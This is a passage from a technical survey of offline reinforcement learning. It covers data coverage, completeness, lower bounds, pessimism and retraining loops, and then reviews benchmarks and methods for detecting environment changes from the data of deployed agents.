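*All-policy coverage* requires only that $C_\pi$ stay below some limit for every policy. An algorithm can then estimate every policy's return and choose the best policy. The limit can be small even in a large environment if most policies lead to much the same places. In other environments, no log can meet a small limit. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of choices ends somewhere different. If each path has ten two-way choices, some policy has a $C_\pi$ of at least 1,024, whatever the log contains.

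*Single-policy coverage* limits the coefficient of only one policy, usually an optimal one. With suitable algorithms, this is enough to learn a policy that does about as well as the covered one. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the example of autonomous driving data, which typically come from human drivers and cover little besides the way people drive.

*Feature coverage* applies when the value of an action is a weighted sum of known features. The records must then vary enough in every direction of the feature space, but they needn't include every state. Suppose route A runs entirely on motorways, route B runs entirely on back roads, and a third route is half of each. If the success rate depends linearly on the share of back roads, the rates of 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B imply 0.6 for the third route. The third route's concentrability coefficient is infinite because the log contains no trips on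 it, but the log still covers its features. The route therefore counts as covered even though the agent never observes it. If a landslide there broke the linear rule, trips on A and B would not reveal it.

### Realizability and completeness

A policy's *value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A large environment has too many states to estimate the values for each one separately, so the algorithm chooses from a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate value functions, such as all linear functions of the features or all neural networks of a certain size. *Realizability* means that $\mathcal F$ contains the true value function.

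In supervised learning, realizability and good data are enough. They aren't enough here because the log contains rewards but no values. Most algorithms therefore estimate the value of one state from their estimate for the next, using the *Bellman operator*

$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[f(s',a')\bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. Fitted Q-evaluation, the textbook method, starts with any candidate $f$, fits a new candidate to $\mathcal T^\pi f$ on the logged records, and repeats. *Completeness* means that $\mathcal T^\pi f$ is in the class whenever $f$ is, so every one of these fits has a correct answer available.

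Without completeness, the method can diverge even with unlimited data and a realizable class, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996. One example has two states and no rewards, so the true value is zero everywhere. The agent always moves to the second state. The class has one adjustable number $w$ and gives the first state the value $w$ and the second $2w$, which is exactly right at $w=0$. If both states are equally common in the log, each round fits $w'$ and $2w'$ to the same target, $2\gamma w$. The best fit is $w' = 1.2\,\gamma w$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $w$ grows by 14% per round and is nearly 14 times its starting value after 20 rounds. If the log contained only the second state, where the policy spends almost all its time, $w$ would shrink by 5% per round.

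Enlarging a class can't break realizability, but it can break completeness. In this example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete. Adding the function with $w=1$ makes it incomplete, because the operator maps that function to one with the value 1.9 in both states. A bigger network therefore won't necessarily help an engineer who gets poor results. Jiang and Xie describe model selection as one of the hard problems of the field.

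### How a blind spot can cost ten billion records

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that an algorithm can need exponentially many records even with feature coverage and realizability. The proof uses an environment with $H$ levels. Each level has one special state and $m = d/2$ ordinary states, where $d$ is the number of features. The log contains every ordinary state with both actions equally often, which gives the best possible feature coverage, but it never contains a special state.

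The features make the special state's value $\sqrt m$ times that of an ordinary state where the agent takes the first action. That action leads to the special state one level down, so the values grow by a factor of $\sqrt m$ per level going up from the last level. In the last level, the ordinary states give rewards of $+1$ or $-1$ with an average of $r_0$. The log contains no other information about rewards, because all other rewards occur in special states.

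The agent starts in the special state at the top. If $r_0$ is zero, every policy has a return of 0, and if $r_0$ is $m^{-H/2}$, every policy has a return of 1. With 20 features and ten levels, the analyst has to distinguish an average reward of 0 from one of 0.00001, which takes on the order of $m^H$, or ten billion, records. In general, the number of records grows like $(d/2)^H$. Every policy's value function is linear in the features, so realizability holds in its strongest form. An agent that could act would need only one step to tell the two cases apart, because the starting state gives a reward of 0 in the first case and about 0.68 in the second.

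The concentrability coefficient in this example is infinite, but Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a finite coefficient doesn't solve the problem either. In their construction, the agent makes one choice, between a sure payoff of 3/8 and a lottery (ignoring discounting). The lottery leads to one of a set of *planted* states, which are hidden among many intermediate states. No policy can reach the unplanted states, but the log contains every intermediate state equally often. The table compares two environments that the algorithm has to tell apart.

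| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X, which pays 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of logged moves that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of logged moves that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share of logged moves that lead to Y, which pays 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
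| Average payoff of the lottery | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The sure payoff is better in the first environment and the lottery is better in the second, but the overall frequencies in the log are identical. The log doesn't include the reward at Z, which would also distinguish the two environments. An analyst would have to see the same intermediate states several times to work out which are planted. With $S$ states, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ records, although the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 and the class contains only two candidate functions.

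For a billion states, $S^{1/3}$ is only a thousand. The result matters more for continuous states, where no fixed number of records is enough for every such environment. It also shows that data can mislead by including too much. Che compares such records to those of a cleaning robot that someone has placed on a shelf it could never reach. An agent free to act could play the lottery 50 times and would then pick the right option about 97% of the time.

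### Conditions that restore efficient learning

Che collects the known results. In the table, "manageable" means that the number of records grows only as a power of quantities such as the number of features and steps, and doesn't depend on the number of states.

| What the candidate functions can represent | What the log covers | Form of the log | Manageable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy's value | Every feature direction | Separate transitions | No |
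| Every policy's value | Every policy | Separate transitions | No |
| Every policy's value, linear in features | Every policy | Whole episodes | Yes |
| A complete class | Every policy | Separate transitions | Yes |
| Linear rewards and transitions | One policy | Whole episodes | Yes, compared with that policy |
| One policy's value | One policy | Whole episodes | No |

Whole episodes help because they contain only states that the agent can reach, and because the algorithm can add up actual rewards over several steps instead of relying on its estimate of the next state's value. Tkachuk and colleagues proved this result in 2024. The number of episodes grows polynomially, as $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the coefficient, $H$ the number of steps, $d$ the number of features and $\varepsilon$ the permitted loss in return. With a coefficient of 2, ten steps, ten features and a permitted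 loss of 1, this comes to 1.6 trillion episodes before constants. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient.

Foster and colleagues note that realizability is also enough when transitions are deterministic, because one record then reveals everything about what follows an action. It is also enough under a stronger form of coverage, in which no transition leads to any state much more often than that state appears in the log. Wang and colleagues show that linear evaluation works if, at each step, the features in the log are distributed much as they would be under the target policy.

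Completeness needn't hold exactly. Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, measures how much of $\mathcal T^\pi f$ the class fails to capture, but only for candidates $f$ that nearly satisfy their own Bellman equation. If the class is realizable, the missing part shrinks to zero as the candidates approach the true value function. Incompleteness then multiplies the amount of data the algorithm needs, much as poor coverage does, instead of leaving an error that no amount of data removes. There is thus a range of harder but still solvable problems between the complete case and the exponential lower bounds.

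### Pessimism

An algorithm that selects the policy with the highest estimated return tends to select one whose logged returns are high by chance. Suppose the log also contains three trips on each of 100 side roads, all with a true success rate of 0.5. About 12 will have a perfect record by chance. The algorithm would choose one of these over A and average 0.2 fewer successes per trip.

*Pessimism* avoids this by choosing the option with the highest lower confidence bound. A simple bound for an average over $m$ trips is

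$$\hat\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that the true rate is lower. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a perfect record over three trips has a lower bound of 0.29, while A's 9,900 trips have a lower bound of 0.69, so the pessimist takes A. If all the lower bounds hold, the chosen option is really at least as good as its own bound, which is at least as high as A's bound. The pessimist's loss relative to A is therefore at most the gap between A's true rate and A's bound, or about 0.01. Uncertainty about the other options doesn't enter, which is why single-policy coverage can replace all-policy coverage.

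UCB algorithms choose the highest *upper* bound instead, because they can correct a mistake on the next few trips. With a fixed log, nobody discovers the mistake before deployment, so it is safer to keep to states and actions that the log covers well.

Pessimism also works over many steps. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, analyse an algorithm that starts at the last step and works backwards. It estimates the value of each action, subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for an action with $m$ records, and picks the best action that remains. Up to constants and logarithms, the resulting policy falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by at most

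$$H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,d_h^{D}(s,a)}},$$

where $h$ is the step. A rarely logged pair matters only as much as the optimal policy visits it. A refined version of the penalty uses the variance of the outcomes, so it is smaller where actions have predictable results, and Yin and Wang prove that its bound is nearly the best possible for each individual environment. They also treat the case where the optimal policy visits pairs that the log doesn't contain. Pessimism can't close that gap. If B is missing from the log, it could have a success rate of 1, and the pessimist who stays on A would then lose 0.3 per trip.

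With neural networks, the lower bounds are mostly heuristic. One common method trains two networks and uses the lower of their estimates, which equals the average minus a penalty of half their difference. But two networks trained on the same log can give the same wrong value for an unvisited state, and the penalty there would be zero. Jiang and Xie list several ways such practical methods differ from the algorithms that have guarantees.

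### What a change does to the guarantees

All these guarantees assume that the log and the deployment share one environment. The concentrability coefficient doesn't reflect changes that happen after the agent has collected the log. If the bridge on B opens later, the coefficient for "always B" is still 100 and the error bound stays the same, but the true error now also includes the effect of the change on the policy's return. That effect doesn't shrink as the log grows.

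In the two-route example, the log contains 100 old trips by B, half of them successful. The formula above gives a lower bound of 0.38, and changing its minus sign to a plus gives an upper bound of 0.62. But B's true success rate is now 0.9. With 10,000 old trips, the bounds would be 0.49 and 0.51, so better coverage of the past would make the analyst more certain of the wrong rate.

Changes in transitions can also undermine coverage, because a policy's occupancy depends on the environment. Suppose roadworks divert route A through a district that the agent has never entered. The policy "always A" had a coefficient close to 1 on the old log, but it now visits states that the log doesn't contain, so its coefficient is infinite. The operator can't calculate this from the log, because the new occupancy depends on the roadworks.

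Both of B's bounds lie below A's 0.7, so a pessimist stays on A, and so does an optimist who uses the same bounds. If old data are discounted, the optimist tries B again only once the 100 trips count for fewer than about 33, because B's upper bound is then higher than A's. That happens after two rounds if the operator halves the weight of old trips at each retraining and A's record stays fresh. Discounting makes B look worse to the pessimist, because having less data moves B's lower bound further below 0.5, so a method built to avoid unfamiliar actions will keep avoiding B however old B's data become.

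Jiang and Xie distinguish between maximising the worst-case return and minimising the worst-case regret, and the second kind of caution can lead the operator to try B again. Suppose the operator discards all the old data on B, so that its success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. "Always A" has the highest worst-case return, but its worst-case regret is 0.3 per trip, because B might succeed every time. A policy that takes B on a share $p$ of its trips loses $0.3(1-p)$ per trip if B always succeeds and $0.7p$ if B always fails. These are equal at $p = 0.3$, where the worst-case regret is 0.21. Minimising worst-case regret therefore sends 30% of the trips to B, so the log includes B again. If B hasn't changed, this loses 0.06 successes per trip, far more than a well-chosen schedule of probes would, but the operator needs only one short log of this kind.

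### The retraining loop

Operators usually deploy a trained policy, collect a new log and train again. Yin and colleagues point out that a trained model's predictions often serve as interventions, which change the distribution of future data. For example, a recommendation system influences what its users watch and then learns from what they watched.

In the two-route example, 100 of the 10,000 trips in the first log use B. Offline learning correctly returns "always A", so the next log contains no trips by B. If the operator trains only on the new log, the algorithm has no data on B. If the operator combines the logs, the 100 trips by B remain but make up a smaller share of the total. After nine more logs of 10,000 trips, the concentrability coefficient for "always B" has risen from 100 to 1,000. The number of records has also grown tenfold, so $C_\pi/n$ is the same as at the start. The error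 bound for B is therefore unchanged, up to logarithmic factors, even though all the trips by B are now nine logs old.

Many practical methods avoid such an abrupt switch by penalising the new policy for departing from the one that collected the data. The penalty slows the loss of coverage but does not stop it. If the penalty is one fifth of the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, the best new policy multiplies the odds of taking B by $e^{-5\times 0.2}$, or 0.37. After five rounds of retraining, B's share has fallen from 1% to less than one trip in 10,000. Each policy is close to the previous one and well covered by the previous policy's log, but a bridge that opened after that could go unnoticed for years.

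To keep B in the log, the operator has to pay for probes.

### Coverage when the agent can still act

An agent that collects its own data benefits if a log with good coverage could exist, even though it doesn't need to have one. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines the *coverability* of an environment as the smallest all-policy concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. Coverability is 2 for the two routes, achieved by dividing the data evenly between them, and at least 1,024 for the tree with ten junctions.

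They prove that, with a complete class, an existing algorithm called GOLF has a regret over $T$ episodes of at most about

$$H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,T},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the coverability. The agent doesn't have to know the ideal distribution. GOLF keeps every candidate value function that is consistent with the data so far, follows the one that promises the highest return, and discards it if the results contradict it. Optimism thus leads the agent to the places it needs to cover.

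Single-policy coverage has no such use online. A good policy's own occupancy always covers that policy, so the existence of a covering distribution doesn't indicate how hard the policy is to find. The assumption is valuable in offline learning because somebody has already found a good policy and recorded it.

GOLF's guarantee assumes a fixed environment. The algorithm gives old records full weight, so once it has settled on A, the old trips by B count against the bridge just as they do for an offline learner. Yin and colleagues also review *low-adaptive exploration*, in which the agent can change its policy only a few times and collects a batch of data between changes. The retraining loop has the same structure, except that nobody chooses the batches for the information they would provide.

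Recent work on *imitation learning*, where a learner tries to match an expert's performance, identifies another benefit of fresh interaction. An offline learner gets recordings of the expert, while an interactive learner acts in the environment and asks what the expert would do in the states it reaches. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin et al., 2026) studies learners whose class contains the expert's value function but perhaps not the expert's policy. This can be a much weaker requirement than containing the policy, since an expert may choose between equally good actions in complicated ways that don't affect the return.

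Their interactive algorithm, OVI, learns one step of the task at a time. It runs the policy it has learned for the earlier steps, asks for the expert's actions in the resulting states, and then learns the next step. The number of queries it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and doesn't depend on the number of states. Viano and colleagues prove that without interaction, every algorithm under the same assumption needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's possible policies. The learner can match the expert's return by a different path, through states that the expert's recordings don't cover.

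On simulated control tasks, with 50 random seeds and an expert network of width 64, OVI did better than the offline methods and an interactive method that copies actions. Its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

Unlike an old log, these queries provide data about the states the learner visits now, but they don't cover other states. If the learner takes A and the expert, asked at the junction, also says A, there is still no trip by B. The learner will find out about the bridge only if the expert has learned of it some other way.

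## What do the monitors used on deployed agents see, and what do they miss?

An operator who doesn't want to run probes can instead monitor the data the agent already produces. Most research on such monitors is called *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, which for an agent means recognising situations that didn't occur in training. A monitor may test observations, transitions, rewards or whole trajectories. All these data come from places the agent visits, so by the identical-logs argument they can't reveal a change that affects only places it never goes. Each type of monitor also misses some changes in the places the agent does visit.

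### How researchers test monitors

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compare eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated task in which an agent lands a spacecraft. They train one policy, freeze it, and fit each detector to 30 normal runs. They then run the policy 20 times for each of nine changes. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and the change begins at step 166. Five changes edit the recorded observations after the run, for example by adding noise or replacing each reading with an earlier one. The other four interfere with the simulator during the run, for example by making the lander move too far at every step.

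The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen step after the change has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal step. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A detector's AUROC depends heavily on which normal steps the researcher uses for comparison. Many scores drift during a run even when nothing changes, so comparing late steps with early ones counts that drift as detection. One detector, which measures how fast similar trajectories diverge, averaged 0.90 in that comparison. Its average fell to 0.54 when Mittag and colleagues compared each step with the same step of a normal run from the same random seed. All AUROC figures below use this matched comparison.

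An earlier critique concerned the changes themselves. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that benchmarks mostly added fresh random noise at each step or made a constant change such as stronger gravity. Dust on a camera lens makes consecutive readings wrong in the same way, and a detector that judges each step separately may miss that pattern. Their scenarios therefore use noise that depends on its own past, such as

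$$Y_t = 0.95\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random term. They add it to the agent's observations in some tests and to the state of the environment in others.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) follows up on the LunarLander benchmark and covers fifteen detectors and six environments, with ten policies per environment. The table gives some of its AUROC results for LunarLander.

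| Monitor | What it tests | Readings shuffled in time | Movements scaled up | Readings delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Single observations | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Time-series features | Recent windows of observations | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Forward prediction error | Transitions | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

### Observations

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation $x_t$ lies from the normal average $\mu$:

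$$z_t = (x_t-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x_t-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of normal observations, which records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. If a vehicle's speed averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, a reading of 65 has a score of 9.

Such scores work well when a change moves the readings to unusual values. A related detector, which estimates how common each observation is in normal data, reached 0.997 in the first benchmark when all the readings shifted at once. It also did best, at 0.919, when an engine sometimes ignored its commands and repeated an old action. This fault soon pushed the lander into unusual positions, which the detector flagged without any information about the engines.

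If the readings arrive late or in the wrong order, each one may still look normal, and in the table the Mahalanobis distance performs at or near chance in these cases. It would also miss a change in how often trips by route A succeed if the vehicle still drove at the same speeds through the same streets.

### Trajectories

Some monitors test sequences instead of single observations. The time-series detector in the table computes averages, spreads and step-to-step differences over a recent window, which is why it detects shuffled readings. DEXTER, from Nasvytis and colleagues, extracts a much larger set of such features and scores them with isolation forests, which measure how easily random splits separate a data point from the rest. A second version, DEXTER+C, accumulates the scores over time as CUSUM does.

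In its authors' tests, DEXTER clearly outperformed the leading detectors, including PEDM, which checks transitions. But on the changes in the follow-up benchmark, DEXTER averaged 0.905 and PEDM 0.917. DEXTER was also slower, taking about 18 milliseconds per step compared with 0.2 for PEDM.

Lee and Shim's edit-distance method compares whole runs. If a normal run is "depot, A, shop, depot" and a recent one is "depot, B, shop, depot", one substitution turns the second into the first, so their distance is 1. A persistent rise in such distances suggests that transitions have changed. But the method misses a drop in what the agent earns at each place if the agent still visits the same places in the same order. It also can't distinguish a diversion by roadworks from the agent's own decision to take B, because both produce the same sequence.

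### Transitions

A transition monitor learns a model of what normally follows each action in each state, then measures how far the actual result is from the model's prediction. PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) trains several neural networks that each predict a distribution over next states. It draws samples from all of them and uses the smallest squared error as the anomaly score, so a transition looks anomalous only if no sample is close to the actual next state.

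PEDM had the best average in the first benchmark, at 0.874. In the follow-up, the best detector was ACTI, with 0.958. ACTI uses one model to predict the next state and another to reconstruct the previous one, and compares how well the two fit. Mittag and colleagues also tested a version with only the forward model, and found no significant difference in AUROC. The simpler version raised alarms about two steps sooner, so they recommend it. Its score is

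$$S_t = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=0}^{19}\frac{\lvert i_{t-j}-\mu(t-j)\rvert}{\sigma(t-j)}, \qquad i_t = -\ln q(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $q$ is the learned probability of the transition, and $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation of $i_t$ at step $t$ of normal runs. The method thus expects bad predictions at steps that are always hard to predict, such as touchdown, and averages the last 20 steps to reduce noise.

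The reported detection delays are hard to compare across studies because the environments, changes and alarm thresholds all differ. PEDM took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm in the first benchmark, but only 12.5 in the follow-up. The first study set PEDM's threshold at the highest score in held-out normal data, while the second set it so that 5% of normal steps would raise an alarm. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of about 20 steps. ACTI's delay of 11 steps is better than that, but an operator could hardly tolerate false alarms on 5% of normal steps.

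Some detectors use a transition model without checking its predictions against what happened. *Ensemble disagreement*, for example, measures how much the predictions of several trained models differ from one another, which indicates how unfamiliar a situation is. If the outcome of an action changes in a familiar state, the score stays the same until the change takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar.

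Transition monitors also miss changes that affect only rewards. When Mittag and colleagues changed only the rewards, the transition monitors' scores stayed exactly the same. A version of CUSUM that tracks rewards had an AUROC of up to 0.96 on the same data.

### Rewards

Greenberg and Mannor's *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* presents a reward monitor for agents that have finished training. The monitor needs no model of the environment and doesn't interfere with the agent. Rewards are hard to monitor because they depend on one another within an episode and follow different distributions at different steps. For example, a walking robot may earn little while it gets up to speed, and one stumble can lower its rewards for many steps.

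Their solution treats the rewards of an episode as one vector and tests for a drop in its mean. They derive a test with the greatest possible statistical power for this problem. A textbook result shows where the gain can come from. If the rewards $r$ are normally distributed and every step's average falls by the same amount, the most powerful test uses the weighted sum

$$\mathbf 1^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\mu - r),$$

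where $\mu$ is the vector of normal averages, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones.

Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and wear lowers both averages by 1. The plain total falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the drop is hard to see. The weighted sum gives the noisy reward a hundredth as much weight as the steady one, so it falls by 1.01 with a standard deviation of about 1. An operator would need about 25 times as many episodes to detect the drop from plain totals as from weighted sums.

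Greenberg and Mannor report that their test was often orders of magnitude more powerful than standard tests on control tasks. They control false alarms during continuous testing with a bootstrap, which resamples recorded data.

A reward monitor measures only performance, so it would miss both the bridge on B and dormant changes, such as a weakened joint that the current task doesn't use.

### Is the change on the agent's path?

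In all these experiments, the researchers put the change where the agent would encounter it. Editing a recorded observation changes a state that the agent has already visited. Nasvytis and colleagues add noise that reaches the agent at every step, and Greenberg and Mannor test on rewards that have deteriorated.

One of the nine changes in the LunarLander benchmark scales the lander's movement only when the agent commands the main engine, so it comes closer to a blind spot. PEDM again did best, but its AUROC was only 0.636 and it never raised an alarm.

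Part of this poor result is arithmetic. Every step after the start of the change counts as anomalous, whether or not the engine is on. Suppose the change affects a share $f$ of the steps and the rest look normal. Even a detector that recognises every affected step must guess on the others, so its AUROC is

$$f\times 1 + (1-f)\times 0.5 = 0.5 + f/2.$$

Such a detector would score 0.636 if the change affected 27% of steps. For the bridge, where the agent takes B on 1% of trips, the detector would score 0.505. If the agent never took B, it would score exactly 0.5.

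The follow-up benchmark removes such cases before any detector runs. It excludes a change if its trigger occurs on fewer than 20% or more than 80% of normal steps. It also requires every change to have at least five distinct levels of measurable effect on the data from a pilot policy. A change in a place the pilot policy never visits has no effect on that data at any level, so it would fail this requirement.

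Mittag and colleagues chose these rules to compare detectors fairly, without looking at how the detectors performed. Of the 54 combinations of change and environment, 39 passed. The headline average of 0.958 uses only the four changes that passed in all six environments: noise, missing readings, a shift of all readings and a stuck control. They draw no conclusions about the excluded cases. Their results are good evidence about faults that the agent keeps encountering but no evidence about states it rarely or never visits.

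### When a new policy looks like a new environment

The benchmarks also freeze the policy during each test, so they don't measure the false alarms caused by a change in behaviour, which an operator who retrains the agent will encounter. Suppose an agent takes A on 90% of its trips, and an update makes it split them evenly between A and B. Neither route has changed, but a monitor of locations would detect far more visits to B than before, and a monitor of edit distances would flag unusual routes. The overall success rate would fall from 0.68 to 0.60. A reward monitor would correctly report the drop, but an operator would be wrong to infer from it that the environment had changed.

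A simple remedy is to compare each action's results only with earlier results of the same action. B's success rate would then look about the same as before. This works if the agent has taken B often enough to have a useful record and nothing else that affects the outcome has changed.

*WATCH* offers a more general solution, which reweights the old data to match the new inputs. The method starts from *conformal p-values*. Give each case a score $v$ that measures how unusual it is, such as the gap between a model's prediction and the outcome. The p-value of a new case is the share of cases, itself included, with a higher score. Ties count as a random fraction $u$ between 0 and 1:

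$$p = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\Bigl(\mathbb 1[v_i > v_{n+1}] + u\,\mathbb 1[v_i = v_{n+1}]\Bigr).$$

If 2 of 99 old cases score higher than the new one, its p-value lies between 0.02 and 0.03. When the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

A *test martingale* turns a series of p-values into a monitor by tracking the money of a gambler who bets on them, much like the gambler behind the confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 and bets on small p-values, so that the money is multiplied by $1.5-p$ after each case. If the p-values are uniform, this factor averages 1, so the bet is fair. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies the money by 1.48, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. With a permitted error rate of 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when the money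 reaches 100, for example after twelve p-values of 0.02 in a row. *WATCH* divides the money between bets on small p-values, bets on large ones and no bet.

### How weights correct for the agent's own shift

Suppose the score is the duration of a trip, and every trip by route B takes longer than any trip by route A. The old log has 90 trips by A and 10 by B. When the updated agent starts taking B half the time, each trip by B has a p-value below about 0.1, because at most 10 of the 100 old trips took longer. The gambler's money would reach 100 after about 33 trips, although neither route has changed.

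A weighted conformal p-value replaces the equal shares $1/(n+1)$ with shares proportional to the ratio of each kind of case's new frequency to its old one. For actions, this ratio is the importance weight from off-policy evaluation. Each old trip by A gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and each old trip by B gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$, so the two groups have equal total weight. P-values for trips by B range from about 0 to 0.5, and those for A from about 0.5 to 1. Because half the new trips use each route, the p-values are close to uniform overall, and the gambler has no pattern to bet on.

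The monitor can still detect real changes. If roadworks make every new trip by B longer than all the old ones, p-values for B fall below 0.05, while those for A stay between 0.5 and 1. This gambler's money would reach 100 after about 110 trips.

*WATCH* estimates the weights instead of assuming they are known. A second martingale monitors only the inputs, and when it detects a shift, a classifier starts learning to tell new inputs from old ones, and its estimates provide the weights. An alarm from the main martingale then means either that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or that the estimated weights are wrong. If both martingales react, *WATCH* attributes the alarm to an extreme shift in inputs, which can be misleading when two changes coincide. If the agent switches to B in the same week that B gets worse, both will react, and the operator may blame the switch alone.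 The agent's recorded propensities help because the operator can use them to calculate the weights for its choice of action exactly.

The experiments use ordinary prediction models on tabular data and images. In one, which uses a survey of medical expenses, the inputs shift after 500 of 3,000 test cases without making the predictions less reliable. The unweighted martingale raises an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one doesn't. On photographs, the weighted martingale raises no alarm for mild changes in brightness but does when they become severe. The table gives the average number of cases before an alarm when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, with both methods allowed a 1% probability of a false alarm.

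| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Tracking the model's errors directly |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The advantage mostly disappears under a weaker guarantee that limits only the average time between false alarms. The delays are then 102 and 111 cases for medical expenses, and 156 and 154 for bicycle rentals.

### Where the weights have nothing to work on

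If the new policy never takes route B, the correct weight for every old trip on B is zero, and there are no new trips on it to test. The p-values therefore stay uniform whatever happens on that route.

The opposite case is an agent that starts taking B when the old log contains only trips by A. The ratio of new to old frequency is then infinite, and the new trip carries all the weight in its own comparison. Its p-value equals the random number $u$, which provides no evidence. A classifier would give finite weights instead, so the monitor would compare trips by B with trips by A and might raise an alarm because B takes longer. The alarm would be a reasonable warning that the agent is taking a route missing from the old log, but it wouldn't indicate whether B had changed.

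The theory also restricts how each new case may depend on the past: it may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. This condition, *bag sufficiency*, is enough to make the weighted p-values independent. The fifth version of the paper adds it; the first four left it out, and a counterexample shows that their theorem was wrong as stated. A UCB agent on the two routes can satisfy the condition, since it chooses by its totals for each route. A robot can't in general, because where it goes next depends on where it was last. *WATCH* names AI agents as a direction for future work.

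### Checking an alarm before believing it

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (Vicco Zarate and Vicco, 2026) presents a monitor for an agent whose behaviour changes constantly. The agent evolves many small neural networks and stores those that work, sorted by the physical conditions in which they succeeded. The monitor must therefore distinguish a change in physics from a switch between networks.

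On CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the monitor works as follows.

1. It fits a simple linear model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. It feeds the prediction errors into a form of CUSUM.
3. After an alarm, it collects 50 more transitions and checks whether the old model still explains them nearly as well as a new model fitted to those transitions.
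4. If it does, the monitor attributes the alarm to states that the model hadn't covered, adds the transitions to the model and starts again. Otherwise it declares a change.

The check tolerates a gap of 2 nats per step, which leaves room for a new policy to visit new states but also for real changes to go undetected. The bridge would provide only 0.37 nats per trip, so a monitor with this margin could classify the change as unfamiliar data and absorb it into the old model.

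To test the monitor, Vicco Zarate and Vicco ran 40 episodes in each of three environments and changed how the agent moved every four episodes. A run counted as a success if the monitor detected both changes of environment within five episodes, raised no false alarms and distinguished between the environments. On CartPole, the monitor succeeded in 26 of 30 runs.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, the same approach succeeded in none of 30 runs, even after Vicco Zarate and Vicco recalibrated it. It declared an average of 26 changes per run, when there were only two. When the robot moved in the same way throughout, the monitor still declared 16. Changes in behaviour therefore explain some of the false alarms, but most occur without them. Vicco Zarate and Vicco suspect that a linear model fits a running body poorly because the feet repeatedly hit the ground and leave it.

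### Replaying a fixed test sequence

The solution for HalfCheetah is a *chirp*, a fixed sequence of 64 joint commands. After each episode, the agent resets the simulator and plays the same commands, regardless of which network has been acting. The starting position is also the same apart from a little randomness, so any difference in the robot's response that is larger than this randomness would cause must come from the environment.

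The monitor summarises each response by its energy in eight frequency bands for every sensor. It averages the last four chirps and compares them with the stored average for the current environment, using

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{c=1}^{d}\frac{(\bar\phi_c-\bar\phi_{0,c})^2}{\sigma_c^2\,(1/4+1/n_0)}},$$

where $\bar\phi_c$ is the recent average of feature $c$, $\bar\phi_{0,c}$ is its stored average from $n_0$ chirps, $\sigma_c^2$ is its normal variance and $d$ is the number of features. Without a change, $\Delta$ is about 1. The monitor declares a change when it exceeds 3.

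The chirp succeeded in 29 of 30 runs and confirmed every change of environment after a single episode. It takes 64 steps per 1,000-step episode. Simple sine waves, single impulses and steadily rising frequencies, when used as commands, never met the target in 30 runs, whichever features the monitor used. The successful sequence mixed slow and fast movements.

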